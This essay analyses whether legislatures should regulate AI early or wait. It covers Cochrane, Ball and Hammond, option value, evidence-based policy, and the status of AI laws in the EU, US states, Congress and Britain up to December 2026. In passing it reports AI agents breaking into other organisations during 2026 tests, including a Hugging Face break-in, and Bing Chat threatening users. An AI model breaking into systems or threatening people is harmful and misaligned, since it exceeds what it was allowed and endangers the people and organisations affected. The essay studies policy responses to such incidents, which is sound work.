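### Cochrane and learning from accidents

The economist John Cochrane rejects early regulation more completely. In his essay for *The Digitalist Papers*, a 2024 collection, he writes of new technologies' effects on society that "nobody has ever foreseen the outcome". In a passage that Sooran quotes in *Cochrane’s Law*, he doubts that a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules that now govern the Boeing 737 without killing air travel, because those rules came from decades of experience. He expects AI to follow the same path.

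Cochrane also thinks regulation mostly serves the companies it regulates. In the Cato Institute's *AI*, a podcast interview, he says AI developers in particular might want rules because a company that has just spent $100 billion on a model with a useful life of about six months will lose its money if a newcomer builds on the same ideas. He also fears that officials with the power to approve models before release would use that power for censorship, and would start by asking a chatbot who won the 2020 election.

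Cochrane's historical examples don't fit his argument well. He blames regulation in the 1970s for killing nuclear power over vague fears, but commercial reactors had been running since the 1950s, so those regulators had about two decades of experience. If they got it wrong, their mistake shows that late rules can be bad too. He also writes that the Bush administration banned research on new embryonic stem cell lines in 2001, but President Bush only restricted federal funding for it. President Obama lifted that restriction in 2009, so the case is poor evidence that rules become hard to change.

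American airlines fit his case better. The federal government controlled their fares and routes from 1938 until Congress ended the controls in 1978. The mistake hurt travellers for forty years, but Congress ended it over the objections of most large airlines, which suggests that a legislature that still works can repeal even a rule with powerful beneficiaries.

In the conclusion of his essay, reprinted in Reason's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, Cochrane criticises Daron Acemoglu for arguing that the effects of AI are complex and unforeseeable and that "we" must therefore prepare for them. Cochrane replies that if nobody can foresee the effects, regulators can't do anything about them. This is a good objection to any rule that works only if a particular forecast is right, but it is much weaker against a duty to report incidents, whose purpose is to find out what nobody has foreseen.

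Cochrane wants civil society, academics, the media and public agencies to "detect and remedy problems as they occur". Aviation regulators could do this because plane crashes were visible and did not affect the government's ability to respond. According to the obsolescence argument, AI could make problems harder to detect and governments less able or willing to remedy them. Cochrane doesn't answer that argument and assumes that the institutions will still work when society needs them.

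### Why Ball supported one bill and opposed another

Ball shares some of Cochrane's doubts but not his general opposition. He argues that "regulation invites path dependency", and illustrates this with open-source models, which anyone can download and run. If such models are good and widely available, a few AI companies will have less power over everyone else. But a developer that has given its model away can't watch for misuse or cut off a customer, as a company that runs its model on its own servers can. A law that held developers responsible for misuse could therefore wipe out open models without mentioning them, and leave power with the companies that most needed a check on it.

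He isn't sure of this. He told Wiblin that open source might turn out to be "terrible", and that nobody yet knows whether AI companies will resemble utilities or Standard Oil, the monopoly that dominated American oil refining around 1900. He would take small steps now and put off ambitious ones. But he thinks governments should deal with unlikely catastrophes before they happen, because insurance and lawsuits don't handle those well.

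This helps explain why Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025. By then he had more evidence of danger, because the new reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had impressed him, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview. SB 53 would also do less damage if it was wrong, since it mainly requires disclosure. SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of care on developers and required them to keep the ability to shut down their models.

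Ball supports SB 53 even though it still uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models it covers, the kind of test he expects to age badly. This suggests that he minds a poor definition less when the duties attached to it are light.

Some of Ball's best evidence that rules become hard to change comes from laws unrelated to AI. When he worked in the White House, young staff used AI on their personal accounts because freedom-of-information law might treat their questions to a chatbot as public records. Some agencies had cut staff and had money left over but couldn't spend it on AI to do the same work, because AI came out of a separate IT budget. Each rule probably made sense to the people who wrote it, but together they slowed the adoption of AI, and a law meant to make government more open made some of its AI use harder to see.

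### Institutions built for an industrial economy

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond argues that problems like these are part of a larger mismatch. He thinks the shape of a government depends on what it costs to monitor people, find information and enforce agreements. He cites a study of the United States from 1817 to 1905 by economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, which found that the federal bureaucracy grew as railways and telegraph lines made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials.

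AI will change these costs again, and Hammond expects private companies to adapt sooner than governments. Companies can buy new tools without a long procurement process, and constitutional limits on searches and surveillance mostly don't apply to them. He gives taxis as a small-scale example. In New York City, traditional taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and much of the work of checking drivers moved from a public commission to companies such as Uber.

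Hammond's third instalment, also from the Foundation for American Innovation, extends this into a scenario in which the United States doesn't reform. In the early 2030s, agencies from the 1930s and 1960s lose track of an economy that runs at machine speed. Countries with strong ministries reform their civil services, while the filibuster, judicial review and disputes between agencies stall American reformers. Congress does pass a law requiring safety tests for the most powerful models, but it breaks down in the 2040s, when very powerful computers are everywhere and the owners of private networks decide which systems may run.

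Hammond's account could support the view that legislatures are the wrong bodies to write AI rules, though he doesn't say so himself. A legislature designed for an industrial economy will tend to produce industrial remedies, such as licences, inspections and paperwork, and may assign them to an agency that can't keep up. In *Ninety-five theses on AI* he calls for "firmware-level" reforms to the civil service, procurement, administrative procedure and the structure of agencies. On this view, a legislature should reform how government works before giving it a complicated new law to administer.

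A scenario isn't evidence, however, and even in the taxi example an existing institution eventually regulated the new industry. In 2018, about seven years after Uber arrived, New York's city council limited the number of ride-hailing cars, and the city then set minimum pay for their drivers. By then, though, much of the city relied on the service, so the city government could only set conditions for it.

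The argument also lacks a better candidate than legislatures to write the rules. If legislatures don't write them, private companies will, and in Hammond's scenario this leads to gated cities, private security and an America close to a failed state. Reforming government first would also require many votes and take years, during which AI companies would keep growing.

### The path that inaction sets

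Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser object to the idea that waiting keeps every option open. They compare waiting to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. Companies invest when there is no rule, just as they invest in complying with one. When New York had no rule about ride-hailing, Uber hired drivers, and passengers came to rely on them, until a ban was no longer realistic. In Callander's account, early companies use their influence to protect their own technology, which can also happen without an early law.

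They concede part of the case against early rules. Political agreement is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability, so rules are "more likely to persist than to be revisited" even when new evidence calls for a change. They propose building revision into the law from the start. But the habits and investments that develop without a law also become hard to change, so a critic of early law has to show that a bad statute would be even harder to undo.

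Whether it is riskier to pass a law early or to wait depends on the law. If a reporting requirement proves useless, companies will have wasted some staff time and Congress can repeal it. Repealing a mistaken ban on open-source models may not undo the damage, because the researchers and companies that depended on them may already be gone. Waiting also carries a risk, since an unregulated product can become hard to remove, especially once hospitals, banks and government offices rely on it.

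### How often early statutes fail

The Audio Home Recording Act was a poor law, but one bad statute doesn't show that early statutes are usually bad. Dickinson, Frazier and Cochrane all argue from examples they have chosen, and people remember laws that went wrong better than laws that worked. Their examples show that an early rule can lock in a mistake, but not how often this happens or whether later rules do better.

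A fair test of early laws would start from a list of new technologies rather than a list of bad laws. Researchers would include technologies that legislatures waited to regulate, record when each legislature acted, and decide beforehand what counts as failure. Even then, early laws could look worse than they are, because legislatures tend to act early on the technologies that frighten them most, and those may be harder to govern.

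Britain's limit on embryo research is mixed evidence on whether early rules age badly. In 1990 Parliament made it a crime to keep a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At the time nobody could keep one alive for nearly that long, so this was an early law with a fixed number, the kind that critics expect to age worst. It gave scientists a clear limit, and British embryo research continued under it. Researchers did not come close to 14 days until 2016, when two teams reached about 13 and stopped. Some scientists now want a longer limit because they think the later days could explain why many pregnancies fail.

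## What happened when legislatures moved early, late or not at all

Researchers took 26 years to come close to Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research. The AI laws in this table are much newer. The oldest, the EU's AI Act, came into force in August 2024, and several others don't apply yet, so it is too soon to know how much harm any of them will prevent. But these laws give some evidence of how often legislatures correct an early law, and how often they act after missing a first chance.

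| Jurisdiction | Measure | What happened | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024 | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028, later than planned |
| Colorado | SB 24-205, then SB 26-189 | The governor signed the first in May 2024 and its replacement in May 2026 | The first never took effect; the replacement applies from January 2027 |
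| California | SB 1047 | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Not law |
| California | SB 53 | The governor signed it in September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| California | SB 813 | The governor signed it in 2026 | Law |
| New York | RAISE Act | The legislature passed it in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Sponsors of a federal bill listed it among state frontier safety laws in June 2026 | A federal bill could displace it |
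| Utah | HB 286 | It died in the state senate in 2026 | Not law |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI bill | The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate | Ministers plan changes to a cyber security bill |
| US Congress | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | The Senate removed it from a bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 | Not law |
| US Congress | Great American AI Act, then FRONTIER Act | The draft appeared in June 2026 and the bill in July; a sponsor announced changes in November | No floor vote |
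| US government | White House accord | Six companies signed it in September 2026 | Voluntary |
| US Congress | Permitting law | The president signed it on 3 December 2026 | Law; covers data centres' electricity costs |

### Early laws that changed before they applied

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and the draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states added them during the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these rules with voluntary codes, when France and Germany had promising young AI developers of their own. The rules survived in the deal negotiators reached that December. If the EU had passed the law faster, it would have left a large gap by omitting them.

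Duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act also covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. The duties for most high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices in August 2027. But the bodies writing the technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply, fell behind, so the EU passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028. It also bans AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

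The first postponement delays the high-risk duties by 16 months. Recent estimates suggest that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every four months. At this rate, it would double four times during the delay, from 16 hours of skilled work (METR's minimum estimate for Mythos) to 256 hours, or more than six 40-hour weeks.

The trend may not hold. Between 2019 and 2025 the doubling time was about seven months, which would give only a fivefold increase over the same period. Even if the best models could do tasks 16 times as long, a hiring tool would not become 16 times as dangerous. The calculation shows how far the technology could advance during the delay, but it is weak evidence of how badly the law would then fit.

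Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state AI law, on 17 May 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. According to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement*, Polis soon raised concerns that it went too far. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025, so they moved the start date from February to June 2026.

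Colorado's AI Act had gained stronger opponents by December 2025, when President Trump criticised it by name in an executive order, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act*. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the federal government moved to join the suit, its first such move against a state AI law. Colorado's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement, and on 14 May Governor Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

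The replacement drops the duty of reasonable care, the yearly impact assessments and the duty to tell the attorney general about discrimination within 90 days. From January 2027, companies must instead tell people before an automated system helps make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and must offer a review by a trained person where that is commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) lists a maximum fine of $20,000 per violation and reports that the new law drops the old one's exemption for small businesses. Even this law may start late in practice, because a federal court has barred the attorney general from enforcing it for a set period.

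New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53. They completed the amendments in March 2026, nine months before the law takes effect.

Legislatures therefore changed three of these four early laws before all their main duties had taken effect, while SB 53 took effect on schedule. This weakens the claim that early laws are hard to undo. Dickinson and Frazier expect compliance spending to create groups that defend a statute. Some companies had already built testing programmes because Colorado's 2024 law would have given them a defence in court, but the legislature still replaced it. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) advises companies to keep the programmes as good practice, although the new law no longer rewards them.

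But entrenchment takes time, and these laws were young. Companies that have followed a rule for ten years may defend it more strongly than companies that are still preparing to comply. In Colorado, the federal government also sided with the law's opponents, which isn't typical for early laws.

Most of the changes also reduced the laws' requirements or delayed them, and legislators made them before seeing how the original duties worked. A legislature that can easily change a law may still make it worse this way. Nobody knows whether Colorado's impact assessments would have reduced discrimination, because no company ever had to complete one under the law. The EU learned before its deadline that the standards weren't ready, while Colorado's legislators mostly learned how much opposition the law faced.

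The EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's law are also imperfect examples of early law, because evidence of harm already existed. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the EU rules, after tax officials relying partly on an algorithm wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are better examples because they deal with catastrophes that haven't happened.

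### Second attempts in the states

California's legislature quickly got a second chance after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. They reported in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. In 2026 he also signed SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney had first proposed as a way for independent bodies to certify AI models.

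The veto of SB 1047 delayed California's first frontier AI law by a year, and the law that passed left out the bill's duty of care. Critics of SB 1047's design can call this a success for waiting, but supporters of the duty can reply that California passed a law on its second attempt by requiring less of developers.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed HB 286, which would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee with no votes against it. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He could reintroduce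 the bill in 2027, but by then a federal law might prevent Utah from enforcing it.

State legislatures propose far more AI laws than they pass. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, about one in nine, became law. The group wants Congress to override state AI laws, so it has a reason to stress how many there are. Most of these bills have nothing to do with frontier developers. The group has had little success against some of the largest bills. In May it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

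### Britain's missing bill

Britain has no frontier AI law, although it has one of the world's most expert AI agencies. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. It had not introduced a bill by the time Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026, and his government has not introduced one either.

More than 70 MPs and peers have asked Burnham to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, Stan (2026) reported in September in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

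Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that the country had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that Britain lacks the electricity and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a technology lawyer who thinks Narayan overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without permission, but such training is unlikely to be a crime. A developer can also train abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain for copying its pictures to train an image generator, but had to drop that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place there.

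Two weeks later Narayan sounded more willing to act. In a speech on 12 October, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He announced that the government would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords, to deal with AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She thought any reporting duty might fall only on the victims of an attack, such as hospitals or power companies.

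A British law would have limited reach because most leading developers are foreign. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that AISI had recently resumed testing frontier models, after the Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from using them. Parliament can require a company to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but it can't order the American government to allow the test. This may be one reason Burnham is focusing on an international agreement. He told MPs on 30 November that AI was at a "tipping point", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and he wants the G20 countries to sign a compact in November 2027.

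In his speech Narayan gave a historical example of late law that worked. From 1802 Parliament passed laws to protect children in mills and factories, but they achieved little because nobody enforced them. In 1833, 31 years after the first of these laws, it created an inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills, and enforcement slowly improved. The example is encouraging for people who would wait, since industrialisation had made mill owners rich and they still lost. It also counts against a simple version of the argument about citizens' leverage, because the children couldn't vote and neither could most of their parents. But Parliament didn't depend on the mill owners' machines to run the government, and the children's injuries were easy to see.

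### What Congress has and hasn't passed

Congress's clearest decision on AI regulation was to let states keep making their own laws. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

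On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise, the draft Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models, though not how people use them. In return, developers with yearly revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the duties and the limits on states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

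The draft would also have given CAISI a basis in law and $300 million over three years. That is $100 million a year, ten times its current allocation and more than the $84 million IFP thinks CAISI needs for its full programme.

Supporters of state laws attacked the exchange. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the text did not distinguish this from preemption. Brad Carson, the president of ARI and a former Democratic congressman, objected that the draft would turn the states' existing minimum protections into a federal maximum. A group of 203 state legislators also wrote to oppose the draft, warning that technology companies would use its preemption clause to challenge other state laws in court.

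The draft was then split into separate bills. Eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). He and Trahan put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July and which went to a different committee. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk".

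As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. On 19 November, after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan announced that stricter state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version also adds disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

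Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. If he is right, the two sides have agreed for months on much of what a federal law should require, but no such law has passed, partly because they disagree about what should happen to state laws.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. An accord can take weeks to reach, while a statute takes years, but the companies can also leave an accord just as quickly.

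Congress has been more successful with harms that voters can see. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Congress's newest AI-related law, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026, is meant to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. It also protects electricity customers by requiring new data centres to have plans to pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own supply (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). The administration expects the law to lead to more data centres.

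Even popular bills can fail. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for another bill on data centres' electricity costs, but Senate Democrats were able to block it because its supporters had only 57 of the 60 votes they needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

Limits on chip exports may become the next late success. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop a bill that would have put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of Chinese ones. By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to add three stricter bills to the yearly defence package, but Congress had not yet voted on it. The package has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Support for the bills grew after a scandal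 that nobody could have planned for.

The legislatures of California and Utah, Congress and the British Parliament have all missed a chance to pass a frontier AI law. Only California's has since passed one, but the other three have had little time. Congress has been considering the FRONTIER Act for less than five months, and Utah's legislature has not met in regular session since HB 286 failed. The late laws passed in Washington dealt with fake images and electricity bills, and neither limits how developers train or test their models.

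### Ball's prediction that governments would act in time

Dean Ball made a testable case for waiting in 2024, when he opposed SB 1047. In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay from his newsletter, he argued that waiting for better evidence would be too dangerous only if three things were all true:

1. AI models would leap from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, which the bill put at around $500 million in damage.
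2. The dangerous models would be out of control. Their makers might release them for anyone to download, closed developers might control them poorly, open developers might soon release equally dangerous models, or a hostile group or state might build its own.
3. Policymakers would remain indifferent while this happened, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the leap believable, since a model that becomes able to help with cyberattacks could suddenly do a lot of damage. He thought loss of control unlikely and did not believe governments would remain indifferent. During the pandemic, American governments had taken control of much of daily life within weeks. The federal government could also use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to seize the laboratories' computers. If evidence of danger appeared, he expected it to lead to a better bill in Washington, which he thought was better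 placed than California to regulate frontier AI.

The danger arises only if three conditions hold at once, but one of them makes the other two more likely. If models improve in a sudden leap, developers have less time to build controls and legislatures have less time to pass laws. The danger is therefore more likely than it would be if the conditions were independent.

The 2026 incidents partly tested Ball's argument. They were warnings, smaller than the catastrophes SB 1047 described, but he had expected warnings to be enough. He had trusted closed developers partly because they can watch how customers use their models and cut off anyone who misuses them. But the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were OpenAI's own, so there was no customer to cut off.

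Ball was right that policymakers would care. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. In September, 107 House Democrats asked the speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. The commerce department had used existing powers to suspend Anthropic's models in June. That also fits Ball's expectation that the executive would act quickly when it felt threatened.

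By early December, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had still placed no new safety duty on frontier developers. Ball's period of 6 to 18 months, counted from that disclosure, runs from January 2027 to January 2028, so he may yet be proved right. But his third condition is misplaced, because a government can fail without being indifferent. Its members can be alarmed and still disagree about state laws, or face a veto from a president who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

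Evidence of danger has improved some proposals. Trahan's revised bill would cover more kinds of incident, a change the break-ins showed was necessary. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) shows that the AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous system. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured tests, but the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model. The bill also covers only systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing. That threshold comes from SB 1047, and DeepSeek's V3 had made it look doubtful two years earlier.

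Even with the evidence, the binding American laws on frontier safety are still state laws, and the White House has tried to stop state legislatures from passing more of them.

### Anthropic's eighteen months

In October 2024, a month after the SB 1047 veto, Anthropic's post *The Case for Targeted Regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months, arguing that the time for preventing the risks was running out. As evidence, Anthropic cited a test in which AI systems try to fix real software faults. The best model had solved about 2% of the problems in October 2023 and 49% a year later. Anthropic wanted laws that would make developers publish their safety policies and give them reasons to follow those policies. It warned that a legislature that waited for a disaster might pass a hasty and ineffective law.

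The eighteen months after Anthropic's post ended in April 2026. By then California's SB 53 had been in force for four months, and New York's legislature had finished work on the RAISE Act, but it did not yet apply. Colorado's law, which dealt mainly with discrimination, was replaced two weeks after the period ended. The EU's duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but European legislators had approved them before the post was published. Neither Congress nor the British Parliament had passed a law on frontier safety.

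Anthropic got roughly the kind of law it had asked for, but only from two American states. Most of the leading American developers are based in one of them, California, so its SB 53 covers more of the industry than most state laws would. But the law's reporting duty is narrow and did little about the year's incidents.

Anthropic's warning is hard to judge because the company did not specify what would happen if governments missed the deadline. Newsom signed SB 813 after the deadline, so the warning was wrong if it meant that legislatures would no longer be able to pass AI laws. It was close if it meant that AI systems would soon start to cause serious trouble, since the tests in which Anthropic's own models broke into other organisations went back to April 2026.

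## Weighing what waiting gains against the risk of acting too late

Anthropic's eighteen-month deadline rested on the idea that delay is harmful. Delay can also be useful, because it lets a legislature learn more before making a choice that is hard to undo. Economists call this benefit *option value*.

The idea that waiting has value comes from the theory of business investment. A company that builds a factory can't get all its money back if demand disappoints, so it may do better to wait a year even if the factory looks profitable today. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* takes this reasoning from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applies it to AI law. He thinks regulators have a similar option because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve. When technology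 gets ahead of the law, he thinks the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise.

Rinehart doesn't think waiting would leave AI unregulated. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, in addition to consumer protection and product recall powers. He admits that waiting leaves businesses that use AI unsure what the law will require. On existential risk, he argues that detection matters more than prevention. But a government can detect a danger only if someone reports it or lets officials look for it, and most of the missing AI laws deal with such reporting and access.

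Option value can also favour acting early. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* notes that delaying a rule may be especially damaging when the rule guards against irreversible harm. A rule that protects a forest today keeps open uses of it that nobody has thought of yet. Similarly, a law that preserved an agency's expertise and funding would keep later choices open for a legislature. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether the law or the harm would be harder to undo.

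### Waiting for evidence of harm

In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047 objected that nobody had shown the harm it addressed. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, took a milder position, asking for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies.

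*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that waiting produces more evidence on some questions than on others. Companies decide what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some users in February 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. Effects on society are also harder to measure than test scores, so researchers study them less. And a good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the disaster on its tenth.

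They also distrust some of the people who ask for more evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies made the same request to delay regulation, and *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to industry. This is a reason to read such requests carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. By 1965, tobacco companies were trying to cast doubt on strong evidence that smoking caused cancer. But in 2024 there was very little evidence that AI had caused, or nearly caused, mass casualties.

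The more useful part of Casper and colleagues' argument distinguishes two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, such as by banning a use. *Process* regulation governs how they do their work, such as by requiring them to register a large model or write a risk assessment. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to pass a process rule sooner, because the rule would reduce that ignorance.

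They list 15 process rules that would produce evidence, including registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine of these fully in place, while Britain and the United States had one each, a government institute that studies AI. Another rule, which no country had adopted, would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer may find the document, and the rule is meant to counter this. If the law required the documents anyway, and a court could compare a thin one with a competitor's thorough one, companies would have less reason to leave dangers out.

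Casper and colleagues regard the burden of registering models as practically negligible compared with the risks. That may be true of registration, but other rules that only prescribe a process can be burdensome. The US environmental law that requires impact statements obliges federal agencies to study a project's effects, but not to choose the greener option. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, cite a government estimate that the average statement took 1,675 days, or more than four and a half years. Whether a rule restricts conduct is therefore an imperfect guide to how burdensome it is. The number of people who can use the paperwork to stop something may matter more.

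The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, but they didn't say what regulators should do about them. The main remaining dispute is whether the law should require developers to supply the information.

The break-ins of 2026 support Casper and colleagues on this point, because much of what the public knows about them came from the companies. But Congress's response is a problem for anyone, on either side, who expects evidence to settle the matter. Evidence is worth waiting for only if it changes what the legislature does, and Congress received a good deal of it in July but had placed no new safety duty on frontier developers by December.

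### Waiting until compliance is cheaper

A legislature might also wait because AI could make AI laws cheaper to obey. O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are generally on opposite sides of the regulation debate, call this *automated compliance*. The potential savings are large. They cite estimates that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks that regulation requires, and that companies spent about $55 billion on initial compliance with California's 2018 privacy law.

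AI agents could do much of the work that AI laws require. They could attack a model to find its weaknesses, run safety tests, watch for incidents, write reports and track changes in the law. Some developers already use AI to attack models for this purpose. But people would still have to guard data centres and, in some tests, try to trick the model themselves. Faster work also wouldn't shorten a delay that the law sets in days or months, such as the 60- to 90-day pause that Amodei proposed.

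O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a legislature could pass a law before the tools for complying with it are ready and let the duty begin later. An *automatability trigger* would bring the duty into force only when AI could do most of the work of complying. Their example is a bill that fines anyone who exports certain models without permission. The bill would cover a model if its training took more than $10 million of computing and it either made an untrained person 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen or halved that person's costs. Today human experts have to test for these effects, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one.

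The export duty would start one month after the Commerce Secretary found that an automated test met four conditions. The test would have to tell whether the bill covered a model, be wrong no more than 1% of the time in either direction, cost no more than $10,000 per model, and give a summary that people could check. Until then, the duty would not apply to developers, but developers of testing tools would know that a market was coming.

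An error rate of 1% is less reassuring if dangerous models are rare. Suppose the test examined 10,000 models and 100 of them were dangerous. It would catch 99 of the dangerous ones and miss one, which could matter a great deal. It would also flag 99 of the 9,900 harmless models, so half of its alarms would be false, and people would have to work out which ones. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that a malicious developer could use the test as a training signal to build the kind of model it was meant to find.

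Supporters of the trigger accept that it could come too late, if the dangerous ability arrives before the tool that detects it. Nobody can say how likely this is. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* concedes that it is hard to predict when automated compliance will arrive, and that difficult trade-offs remain for now. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, are more confident that companies will need software to comply with AI rules at the required speed and scale, but they say researchers have yet to specify how it should work.

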